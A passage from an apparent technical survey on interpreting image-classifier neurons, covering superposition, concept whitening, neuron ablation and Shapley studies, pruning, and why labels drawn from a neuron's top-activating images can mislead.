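
With p = 0.05, the error is 0.0475 for the separate neurons and 0.0039 for the triangle, about a twelfth as much. With p = 0.5, the error is 0.25 for the separate neurons and 0.56 for the triangle. The errors are equal at p = 1/3. If no two of the concepts ever appeared together, the triangle's error would be zero.

The amount of sharing can also be expressed as a fraction of a dimension. If w_i is the direction of concept i, its capacity, as Shi and colleagues define it, is

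$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

where the sum includes the concept itself. For each concept in the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three concepts together use both of the available dimensions. A concept perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1.

### What the toy model shows

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements without anyone building them in. Their toy model has no images, only lists of numbers x that stand for concepts. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a smaller layer h and then reconstructs it:

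$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column i of W is the direction of concept i. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the squared differences between x and x′, each weighted by the concept's importance.

A model with two dimensions and five concepts of varying importance stored more of the concepts when they were present less often. When they were almost always present, the model gave the two most important concepts a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A model with 80 concepts and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

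The same model without the final ReLU never used superposition. Without the ReLU, every overlap between concepts causes a reconstruction error, and a linear model gains nothing by storing more concepts than it has dimensions. When only one concept is present, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference, but it weakens the true signals too.

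A shortage of neurons is not enough to cause superposition, because training can drop concepts instead. Shi and colleagues describe a more precise condition from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, which uses a simpler, quadratic model. In that model, very important concepts get a dimension to themselves and unimportant ones get none. Concepts of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a concept's variation comes from rare, large values. A concept that is either present or absent meets this condition if it appears in fewer than about 21% of images or in more than about 79%.

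Unlike a convolutional network, the toy model has a linear hidden layer h and applies a ReLU only at the output. Its hidden neurons can therefore have negative activations, and rotating their axes doesn't change the output, because WᵀW stays the same. In the triangle example, a ReLU on the two hidden neurons would turn the bus's (−0.5, −0.87) into (0, 0), and the information about the bus would be lost. A convolutional layer followed by a ReLU could use the same arrangement only if biases kept the sums above zero, or if it had more neurons to represent the negative parts.

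The toy model also differs from a classifier in its task. It has to reconstruct every concept's value, whereas a classifier only has to rank the correct class first. A classifier may therefore not need any concept's exact value, or may not need some concepts at all. Elhage and colleagues report that both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning can form in their models, and say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

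### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Neurons can respond to several concepts even in a layer with enough neurons for all of them. If a layer represents two concepts as perpendicular directions that lie between the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because the directions do not overlap. The concepts are not entangled with each other, even though the neurons are polysemantic.

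According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concepts and neurons are mismatched because the architecture fixes the neuron axes, while training determines the concept directions. ReLUs encourage these directions to align with the axes, but *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that such nonlinear functions do not eliminate polysemantic neurons.

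Another cause is the random weights at the start of training. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of this effect, called incidental polysemanticity. In simplified models with at least as many neurons as concepts, the initial weights can happen to favour the same neuron for several concepts. Noise, or a penalty that encourages few active neurons, can then preserve this overlap. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives a similar summary.

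A rough calculation shows that such coincidences need not be rare. Suppose that 100 concepts each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of concepts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one on average, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number falls to about 0.5. These overlaps are accidental in that another random start would produce different pairs. According to Shi and colleagues, the work demonstrates the mechanism in the simplified models and also reports observing it in trained ones.

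Concepts can also become entangled because they occur together in the training images. If every photograph of a bedroom shows both a bed and a lamp, a single neuron that responds to either object can support the "bedroom" score just as well as two separate neurons. Separating the two concepts would then do little to reduce the training loss, however many neurons are available.

The toy model suggests that this happens mainly when dimensions are scarce. Elhage and colleagues trained it on groups of concepts that were always present or absent together. The model gave the concepts in a group perpendicular directions when it had enough dimensions, and side-by-side directions when it had fewer. When dimensions were scarcest, it merged two concepts a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2, losing the difference between them.

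Concepts that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. In a model with two groups of ten concepts and only ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between concepts from different groups. If image classifiers behave the same way, superposition would tend to combine concepts that rarely appear in the same photograph. This could explain why some polysemantic neurons respond to odd combinations, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers.

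### Why unlabelled images are not enough

A network might learn disentangled concepts without labels if the concepts vary independently. Rudin and colleagues describe generative models, which produce images from a short list of random numbers. Some of these models, when trained without labels on simple collections such as faces, learn to represent age, pose and identity with separate numbers. These models do not yet separate the objects in photographs of whole scenes, possibly because objects such as beds and lamps are not statistically independent.

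Even full independence would not identify the right concepts. Suppose that two independent, normally distributed numbers s and t, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, control the size and the brightness of an object. Define two mixtures of them:

$$u = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixtures u and v are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance as s and t. A generator that takes u and v, converts them back into s and t and then draws the object produces the same images with the same frequencies as one that starts from s and t. So no number of unlabelled images is enough to tell which pair is size and brightness and which is a mixture.

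The argument also works for independent numbers with other continuous distributions. One can rescale each number so that it is normally distributed, mix them as before, and then reverse the rescaling. The new numbers have the same distribution as the old ones, although each new number depends on both old ones.

This result rules out only methods guaranteed to find disentangled concepts from unlabelled images without further assumptions. A network could still have such concepts, and training could still favour them for some other reason. Labels for size and brightness would resolve the ambiguity. The result does not apply directly to image classifiers, which learn from class labels, but a class label such as "bedroom" does not specify how the network should separate beds from lamps. Shi and colleagues make a related point about trained networks, that reconstructing the activations accurately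 is not enough to identify the directions. Identifying them requires explicit assumptions or further access, such as the ability to choose inputs and observe the response.

### Aligning neurons with labelled concepts

When concepts are labeled, researchers can train a network to disentangle them. Rudin and colleagues set the goal that one neuron should carry a concept's whole signal in a layer. They warn against simply training a neuron to detect a concept such as lamps, because the network may need only the light and not the lamp itself. Other neurons could also still carry information about lamps.

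Chen and colleagues developed concept whitening to address a problem in ordinary networks, where the directions for different concepts can be nearly parallel. If the average activations of two neurons are (10, 10), and dogs give (10, 11) and cars (11, 10), the two directions have a cosine of 0.995, although dogs and cars differ from the average in perpendicular ways. Subtracting the average fixes this, but correlation between the neurons can still keep the directions close. Suppose that both neurons now have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and that dogs give (1.2, 0.8) and cars (0.8, 1.2). The cosine is still 0.92, because most of the variation lies along the diagonal that both concepts share.

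Concept whitening replaces one of the network's batch normalisation steps with three operations:

1. Subtract each neuron's average activation.
2. Rescale the space so that every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. In the example, this lowers the cosine between dogs and cars from 0.92 to 0.14.
3. Rotate the axes so that images of each labelled concept have the highest possible average reading on the axis assigned to it.

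If a is the list of activations, μ their average and Σ the grid of their variances and covariances, the new activations are

$$z = Q^{T}W(a-\mu), \qquad W^{T}W=\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad Q^{T}Q = I$$

The matrix W decorrelates the axes and Q rotates them. Any rotation keeps them uncorrelated, so Q can be chosen to match them with concepts. During training, Chen and colleagues update Q with labelled concept images once every 20 batches, and train the rest of the network to classify as usual. The concept images can come from a separate collection, so the main training images do not need concept labels.

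They tested the method on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with concepts from COCO, a collection of images with labelled objects. They replaced one batch normalisation step in networks that others had already trained, then trained them for one more pass through the data. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs with three randomly chosen concepts each.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
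|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The extra pass may account for the slight gains, but the method clearly did not cost much accuracy.

Concept whitening also separated the concepts better. For seven concepts in the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with whitening. This exaggerates the improvement, because whitening also made images of the same concept less similar. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them fell from 0.94 to 0.35. In a third network, which had learned to classify the seven concepts from designated axes without whitening, the ratio was still 0.85, so being able to recognise the concepts did not make their directions perpendicular.

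Chen and colleagues defined the purity of an axis as the probability that an image of its concept scores higher on that axis than an image of another concept, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 14 concepts and several layers, the whitened axes were generally purer than both the best single neuron of an ordinary network and directions fitted to the concept after training. In ResNet-18, purity depended strongly on the layer.

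| Concept | 2nd layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bed | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Person | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The images with the highest readings on the "airplane" axis in the second layer showed white or grey objects on a blue background. Assigning a concept to an axis does not enable an early layer to recognise that concept, so the label "airplane" would be misleading there.

Purity also tests only part of the constraint that Rudin and colleagues set. High purity means that other concepts rarely activate the "airplane" axis, but other axes may still carry information about airplanes. For instance, the "airplane" axis could respond mostly to airplanes in the sky, while another axis helps to recognise those on a runway. High purity is therefore better evidence that several concepts don't share an axis than that one concept is confined to a single axis.

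Decorrelation causes a problem when concepts occur together. Suppose "airplane" and "sky" have a correlation of 0.6 across photographs. Two uncorrelated axes cannot match both concepts perfectly. If they match both equally well, each axis has a correlation of at most 0.95 with its own concept and, at that maximum, 0.32 with the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, and suggest keeping only broad topics uncorrelated while allowing correlated axes within a topic.

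### The leftover axes

Concept whitening gives a meaning to only a few axes. In a layer with 512 axes and seven labelled concepts, the other 505 axes have no label, and the network can mix any other concepts among them in any way.

Unlabelled axes can matter more than labelled ones. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise malignant skin lesions, with one axis for patients under 20 and one for lesions of at least 10 mm. They shuffled the values of one axis at a time between images and measured how much the network's loss grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, while the size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis had no label. The images that activated it most suggest that it responded to the lesion's border, and an irregular border is a known warning sign of melanoma.

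Labelling every axis would be difficult. Rudin and colleagues note that a layer of 500 neurons would need example images for 500 concepts during training. Existing methods also disentangle at most one layer at a time. Applying one set of concepts to every layer would not work because early layers cannot represent complex objects. Arranging thousands of concepts by hand into a hierarchy across layers is almost impossible.

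In their 2026 workshop paper *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues instead assign unlabelled axes to broad concepts. For bird photographs, one group of axes covers nape colour, with one axis each for black, green, red and white napes, and one free axis. If an image has only the general label, training rewards whichever axis in the group responds most strongly. The free axis can therefore acquire its own meaning, but only within the group.

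To test this, they included birds with blue napes but gave blue no axis. The eight images that most activated the free axis showed the same nape colour, which no labelled axis covered and which they interpret as blue. This was a favourable case, since blue was the one colour they had deliberately left without an axis. Some images on the "green" axis showed green leaves behind the bird rather than a green nape.

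With 36 labelled concepts in nine groups, the average purity in the seventh block of ResNet-18 was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for ordinary concept whitening. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts labelled concepts and then classifies images from those predictions, reached 0.77. But another table in the paper lists an average purity of only 0.616 for what appears to be the same network and concepts, and the difference is not explained. On Places365, the advantage over ordinary concept whitening largely disappeared in the deeper layers. Losses in accuracy varied by layer, but most were below 2 percentage points and all were below 5.

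The groups do not remove the need for labels. To cover a layer of several hundred neurons, each of the nine groups would need dozens of free axes, and someone would still have to work out what each axis means. Barton and colleagues tried several free axes per group in exploratory runs, and training remained stable.

### The premises behind inevitability

Concept whitening refutes the idea that a given concept must be strongly entangled with others in any accurate classifier. A researcher who chooses a few concepts in advance can make their directions nearly perpendicular with little loss of accuracy. This does not refute the narrower counting argument, because seven concepts fit easily in 512 dimensions.

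Overlap is inevitable only if a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, rather than dropping the excess. The concepts must also be independent, meaning that no concept's value in an image is just a weighted sum of the others' values. Each concept must have a fixed direction, and the layer's width must be fixed, since adding neurons could end the shortage. Under these conditions, some directions must overlap and some neurons must respond to several concepts, whatever the training method.

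Having more concepts than neurons forces some overlap, but that overlap can be very small or confined to a few neurons. It therefore doesn't show that single neurons are unreadable, which would require strong mixing in most of them. Initial weights and concepts that occur together can increase the mixing, by an amount that depends on the training run and the images.

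## What happens when neurons are removed

A neuron can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "Irish setter", with a score 2 points higher than the next class. Ten neurons each add 0.3 to this lead, and the rest of the network subtracts 1. None of the ten is necessary on its own, because removing any six still leaves a lead of 0.2. Removing a seventh lowers the lead to −0.1, and the network predicts the other class.

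Most removal experiments report accuracy, the share of images for which the right class gets the highest score. Accuracy changes only when the right class gains or loses the highest score on some image, so it can stay the same even if the removed neuron added to every score.

### Removing neurons in random order

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one after another in random order, setting each to zero, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. They tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, they removed neurons only from the last three layers.

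The researchers had shuffled a fraction of the training labels for some of the networks. A network can get a shuffled label right only by memorising the image, so they measured accuracy on the training images. As neurons were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster than those trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. Their explanation is that a general rule works for many images, whereas a network that memorises has to store each image separately. Memorising therefore uses more of the network's capacity, so removing neurons at random is more likely to destroy information the network relies on.

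Without any shuffling, networks that generalised badly also tended to depend more heavily on individual neurons. The researchers trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

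Dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, made the digit networks less dependent on any few neurons, but only up to a point. Networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout lost little accuracy until that share of neurons was removed. Beyond it, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network ends up with only enough copies of a piece of information to withstand the dropout used in training. With three copies and 30% dropout, for example, all three are off in only 2.7% of training steps (0.3³). Removing 80% of the neurons after training gives a 51% chance of losing all three.

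CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to neuron removal than those trained without it. Their neurons were also less selective for single classes, although each neuron's activation carried more information about the classes overall.

### Selective neurons and the classes they affect

Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than other neurons. They measured each neuron's class selectivity with an index that is 1 for a neuron active for only one class, then removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss increased. The rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early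 layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. In ResNet-50, too, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a network, though they had not tested selectivity for features smaller than a class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over 365 equally large classes, so a fall of 0.2 points means a net loss of 73 points summed over all classes, and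 youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of that. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. With 365 classes, the largest drop would probably be sizeable even for a random disturbance, because some class will always be affected more than the rest. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as Network Dissection. The largest drops were smaller for random directions than for neurons, so individual neurons are more specialised for particular classes than random directions are.

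They also confirmed that removing more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less. For the most affected class, however, accuracy dropped more when the removed neuron was more selective. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a neuron was removed, using the neuron's selectivity for each class. They fitted it on three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. It predicted the right class for 38% of the neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

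Both sets of results can be true because overall accuracy and accuracy on the most affected class can rank neurons differently. In a network with 100 classes, suppose that removing neuron s lowers accuracy by 50 points for one class and does not affect the others, while removing neuron g lowers it by 1 point for every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points without s and by 1 point without g, so the unselective neuron g looks twice as important, even though removing s has 50 times as large an effect on the class it affects.

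This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a drop of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5 points. The later layers of those networks may have had enough neurons for each class that none was essential. Batch normalisation, which the networks used unless stated otherwise, may also have spread class information more evenly. Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the damage from removing single neurons in AlexNet. Applying dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced the damage there even more, but increased it in the layer before, as if the specialised neurons had moved down one layer.

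### Removing small groups

Removing the right few neurons can almost eliminate a network's ability to recognize a class. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from AlexNet's last convolutional layer one by one, each time choosing the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average across classes, removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the targeted class by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

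Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. They removed neurons by setting them to zero, without retraining the network. For each class, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one lowered the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images.

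The four most important neurons for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%; guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
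| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern for ski resorts also held on average across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 neurons that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small group of neurons was therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognizing any one class.

The 20 neurons also mattered to other classes. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but a complete failure to recognise ski resorts alone could have lowered it by at most 100/365, or about 0.27 points. Because each of the 365 classes has its own top 20 among the same 512 neurons, the average neuron is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that mattered to many classes matched nameable concepts best, while those that mattered to one class or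 none were harder to interpret. This makes sense if the network breaks scenes down into objects, since a detector for snow or trees is useful for many kinds of scene. It also explains why a neuron can have a clear label without being selective for a class.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, looked for a way to predict which groups of neurons matter. They sorted the neurons in each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more active they were for a chosen class than for other classes, and by how active they were in general. They then removed one group at a time and measured the damage as the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

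In AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, removing the neurons that were both most selective and most active did the most damage. Removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a kind of bird, removing any group from any layer caused a drop of no more than 60 places. The damage was less concentrated in MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, where removing other groups also had an effect.

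The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues predicts little about the effect of removing a neuron, partly because it ignores the neuron's overall level of activity. A neuron that averages 0.01 for juncos and 0 for every other class has the maximum index of 1, while a neuron that averages 2 for juncos and 1 for other classes has an index of only 0.33. If both have the same weight in the junco score, setting the second to zero changes that score 200 times as much on a typical junco photograph. Part of the result therefore follows from the method, because setting a neuron to zero changes its output more when the neuron is more active.

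Ablation to zero may also hide the influence of inactive neurons. Hayne and colleagues found that neurons much more active for other classes than for the chosen one were useful to a separate classifier trained to recognise the chosen class, but removing them did not affect the network's own ability to recognise it. These neurons are already mostly near zero on images of the chosen class, so setting them to zero could not have shown whether their inactivity was evidence for that class.

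### Twenty neurons out of 17,216

Removing one neuron at a time from an intact network underestimates neurons that have substitutes. In the setter example, the loss of any one of the ten neurons leaves the prediction unchanged, so each would get an importance of zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, avoid this by using the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over many partly disabled networks. The value of neuron i is

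$$\phi_i = \underset{\text{orders}}{\text{mean}}\ \big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

where the neurons are switched on in a random order, S is the set already on when i's turn comes, and V is the performance of the network with only those neurons working. If V is 1 when the setter prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, the result changes when the fourth of the ten neurons comes on. Each neuron is fourth in a tenth of all orders, so each has a value of 0.1, and the ten values add up to 1.

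Ghorbani and Zou estimated these values for all 17,216 neurons that come before the final scores in Inception v3, switching neurons off by fixing them at their mean. Removing the ten neurons with the highest values lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random neurons did not change accuracy. So a network can be robust to random removals and still depend heavily on about 0.1% of its neurons. More of the top 100 were in early layers than in deep ones. Later layers build on the output of early ones, so an early neuron can be essential to almost every class while detecting something as simple as vertical stripes.

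To find the neurons that mattered to a single class, the researchers first set aside the 20% of neurons that contributed most to overall accuracy, then searched the rest. For "carousel", removing the top ten neurons they found lowered the class's accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while the network's overall accuracy remained intact. These class-specific neurons were more common in the deeper layers.

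A network with many redundant neurons can still depend on a few others. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network to classify faces by gender, applying dropout to its convolutional neurons during training. Removing almost half of the neurons, starting with the least valuable, did little harm, but removing the 30 most valuable still destroyed the network's performance.

Some neurons contribute to predictions but make them less accurate. A version of the same face classifier was 54.7% accurate on Black women in a test collection balanced by gender and skin colour. After the researchers removed the neurons that had lowered accuracy on this collection, the figure rose to 81.9%, with only a small loss of accuracy on the original test images.

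### Small subnetworks for a single image

Researchers can search for the smallest set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for a single photograph. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, cite earlier work in which VGG-16 kept its prediction for an ImageNet photograph after about 87% of its neurons were removed. This might suggest that the remaining 13% also produced the prediction in the full network.

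Khakzar and colleagues show that removing neurons can activate others that were inactive. These neurons can replace support for the class that was lost through other removals. The smaller network can then give the same answer as the original while relying partly on neurons that were inactive in the original.

To find out how bad this can get, they designed a procedure that removes the least important active neuron at each step and never removes an inactive one. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs until only 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network. This figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the procedure was meant to fail. With the earlier method in its original form, about 8% of the selected neurons had been silent.

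Khakzar and colleagues propose instead to rank neurons by their contribution in the intact network, for instance by gradient times activation, and keep the highest-ranked ones. They then generated images that activated the selected subnetwork as strongly as possible. When they kept only 2% of the neurons for a photograph of figs, the generated images showed figs. For most of the subnetworks they had found by removing neurons, the images looked like noise. This supports the idea that the neurons with the largest contributions carry the decisive features, though it does not show that the other 98% are irrelevant. When they use such a subnetwork to explain a prediction, they hold the other neurons at their original activations instead of deleting them, so those neurons still add to the score.

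They also prove that a neuron with zero output has a Shapley value of zero. The proof covers only combinations of neurons within one layer and uses a baseline of zero, so it does not apply to the mean baseline that Ghorbani and Zou use.

### How much of a network pruning can remove

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster, and their results show how redundant networks can be. *SPRUNN* (Rokh, Azarpeyvand and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters in each convolutional layer, removes those most similar to the others and retrains what remains. A ResNet-110 classified 91.75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after losing 95.63% of its weights, and a VGG-16 classified 93.40% correctly after losing 96.33%. On CUB-200, a harder dataset that requires telling bird species apart, a network classified 71.63% of images correctly after losing 74.75% of its weights.

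These percentages overstate the share of neurons removed. Deleting a neuron deletes both its incoming weights and the weights the next layer applies to its output. If each layer keeps a fraction k of its neurons, a typical layer keeps about k² of its weights. The ResNet-110 kept 4.37% of its weights, which corresponds to about 21% of its neurons.

Other recent results vary. In *Efficient Network Inference via Hardware-Aware Architecture Search, Model Pruning & Quantization* (2026), a small network with about 593,000 weights had an accuracy of 99.24% before pruning, 98.28% at a pruning rate of 70%, and 93.57% at 90%. *PruneX* (2025), which describes a system for training pruned networks on several machines, reports a larger drop in accuracy. A ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.96% to 81.39% when half of its channels were removed, and it had already lost more than 1 point at 20%. The outcome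 depends on which neurons are removed and on the training settings, so no single percentage describes how redundant convolutional networks are.

A neuron may contribute a great deal even if pruning can remove it. Suppose two neurons have identical filters, each outputs 1 for a setter, and each has a weight of 1 for the setter score, so together they add 2. Both contribute, but deleting one and doubling the other's weight gives exactly the same score for every image. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization*, criticise common pruning scores based on filter size because they make it hard to tell what a neuron contributes by itself from what it shares with others. Their own method describes every filter in a layer as a mixture of shared patterns and scores a neuron by the size of its weights in that mixture.

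Doubling the weight in this example represents retraining. When engineers retrain a network after pruning, the remaining neurons can take over work they did not do before. High accuracy after retraining therefore shows that a smaller network can do the task, but not that the original network did not use the removed neurons.

### Contributing and being needed

Removal experiments show that not every neuron is needed for every prediction. Inception v3 can lose random neurons without losing accuracy, and VGG-16 can still recognize ski resorts using only 20 of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer.

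Removal experiments that measure only accuracy do not refute the claim that every neuron contributes. To refute it, a removal would have to leave the network's scores unchanged, and accuracy cannot show whether it did. For any measure of performance V, Ghorbani and Zou state that neuron i contributes nothing only if V(S ∪ {i}) = V(S) for every set S of other neurons. None of the ten neurons in the setter example meets this condition, although each is dispensable. Ghorbani and Zou report that most values in Inception v3 are close to zero, but their method cannot show how many are exactly zero because, to save time, it stops refining its estimate for a neuron once that neuron is clearly inside or outside the top 100.

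Even so, the results weaken the inference from "every neuron contributes" to "single neurons cannot be interpreted". When VGG-16 recognises ski resorts, 20 of the layer's 512 neurons provide most of the evidence, and the top four respond to things one would expect at a ski resort. If all 512 contributed about equally, an explanation would have to cover them all. Because the other 492 each contribute only a little, an explanation can leave them out and still be useful, provided it claims to account for only most of the network's accuracy on that class.

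## Why a single neuron's label can mislead

An explanation that labels the four neurons behind a "ski resort" prediction is accurate only if the labels are. To label a neuron, a researcher usually collects the images that activate it most, or generates images that activate it strongly, and names the neuron after what those images have in common. The label may describe those images perfectly and still be wrong about the neuron, which also responds to thousands of other images.

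### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much a ResNet-50's neurons affect its performance on different images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They define the impact of neuron k on an image x as

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

To calculate ΔAcc, they scored each image 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the neuron, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise, then divided the score by the number of images the full network gets right. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. They ranked the images by the neuron's average activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting with the highest-ranked image. The table gives the average share of a neuron's total impact that comes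 from the top images.

| Images included | First layer | Last stage | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The automatic labelling methods MILAN and CLIP-Dissect describe a neuron from its top images. MILAN uses the top 15, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. On average, these images account for less than 2% of the neuron's impact.

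Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the impact is spread "quite evenly" over all inputs. That description fits the first layer better than the last stage, where an image from the top 100 matters about ten times as much as an average image. Even there, 98% of the impact comes from images outside the top 100.

Measuring a neuron's impact by the change in loss can exaggerate how widely that impact is spread across images, because the loss barely changes on images that the network classifies with confidence. Suppose only two classes compete. If the right class leads by 8 points and removing a neuron cuts the lead by 1 point, the loss rises by 0.0006. If the right class leads by 0.5 points and the removal cuts the lead by 0.2, the loss rises by 0.08, about 140 times as much. A neuron can therefore add most to the scores of the images that activate it most, yet have most of its measured impact on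 other images.

### Weaker activations can mean something else

The lower activation range of neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 contains a different concept from the upper range, not just fainter versions of the same one. Oikarinen and Weng divided the neuron's activation range into eight equal bands and found that snow and skiing classes dominated the high bands, while dogs and similar animals dominated the lower ones. Methods that use only the top images identified the snow but missed the dogs.

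A label based on the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss most of what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for snow, 1.5 for dogs and 0 for anything else, and a collection contains 500 photographs with snow and 6,000 with dogs, with no overlap. The top 500 images all show snow, but photographs of dogs make up 92% of the images that activate the neuron and account for 82% of its total activation.

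Neuron 140, in the same layer, is a milder case. It responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, so a label naming only the birds in the images that activate it most would be too narrow, but "bird" would fit most of its activation range.

### Images that fit the label and leave the neuron silent

A label can also be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. In a collection of six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

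| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the top images can fill in only the first column of percentages, where "animal" does as well as "pet". Most studies with human raters have tested labels using only the top images. Bau and colleagues, for example, asked crowd workers whether a label fitted a neuron's most activating images.

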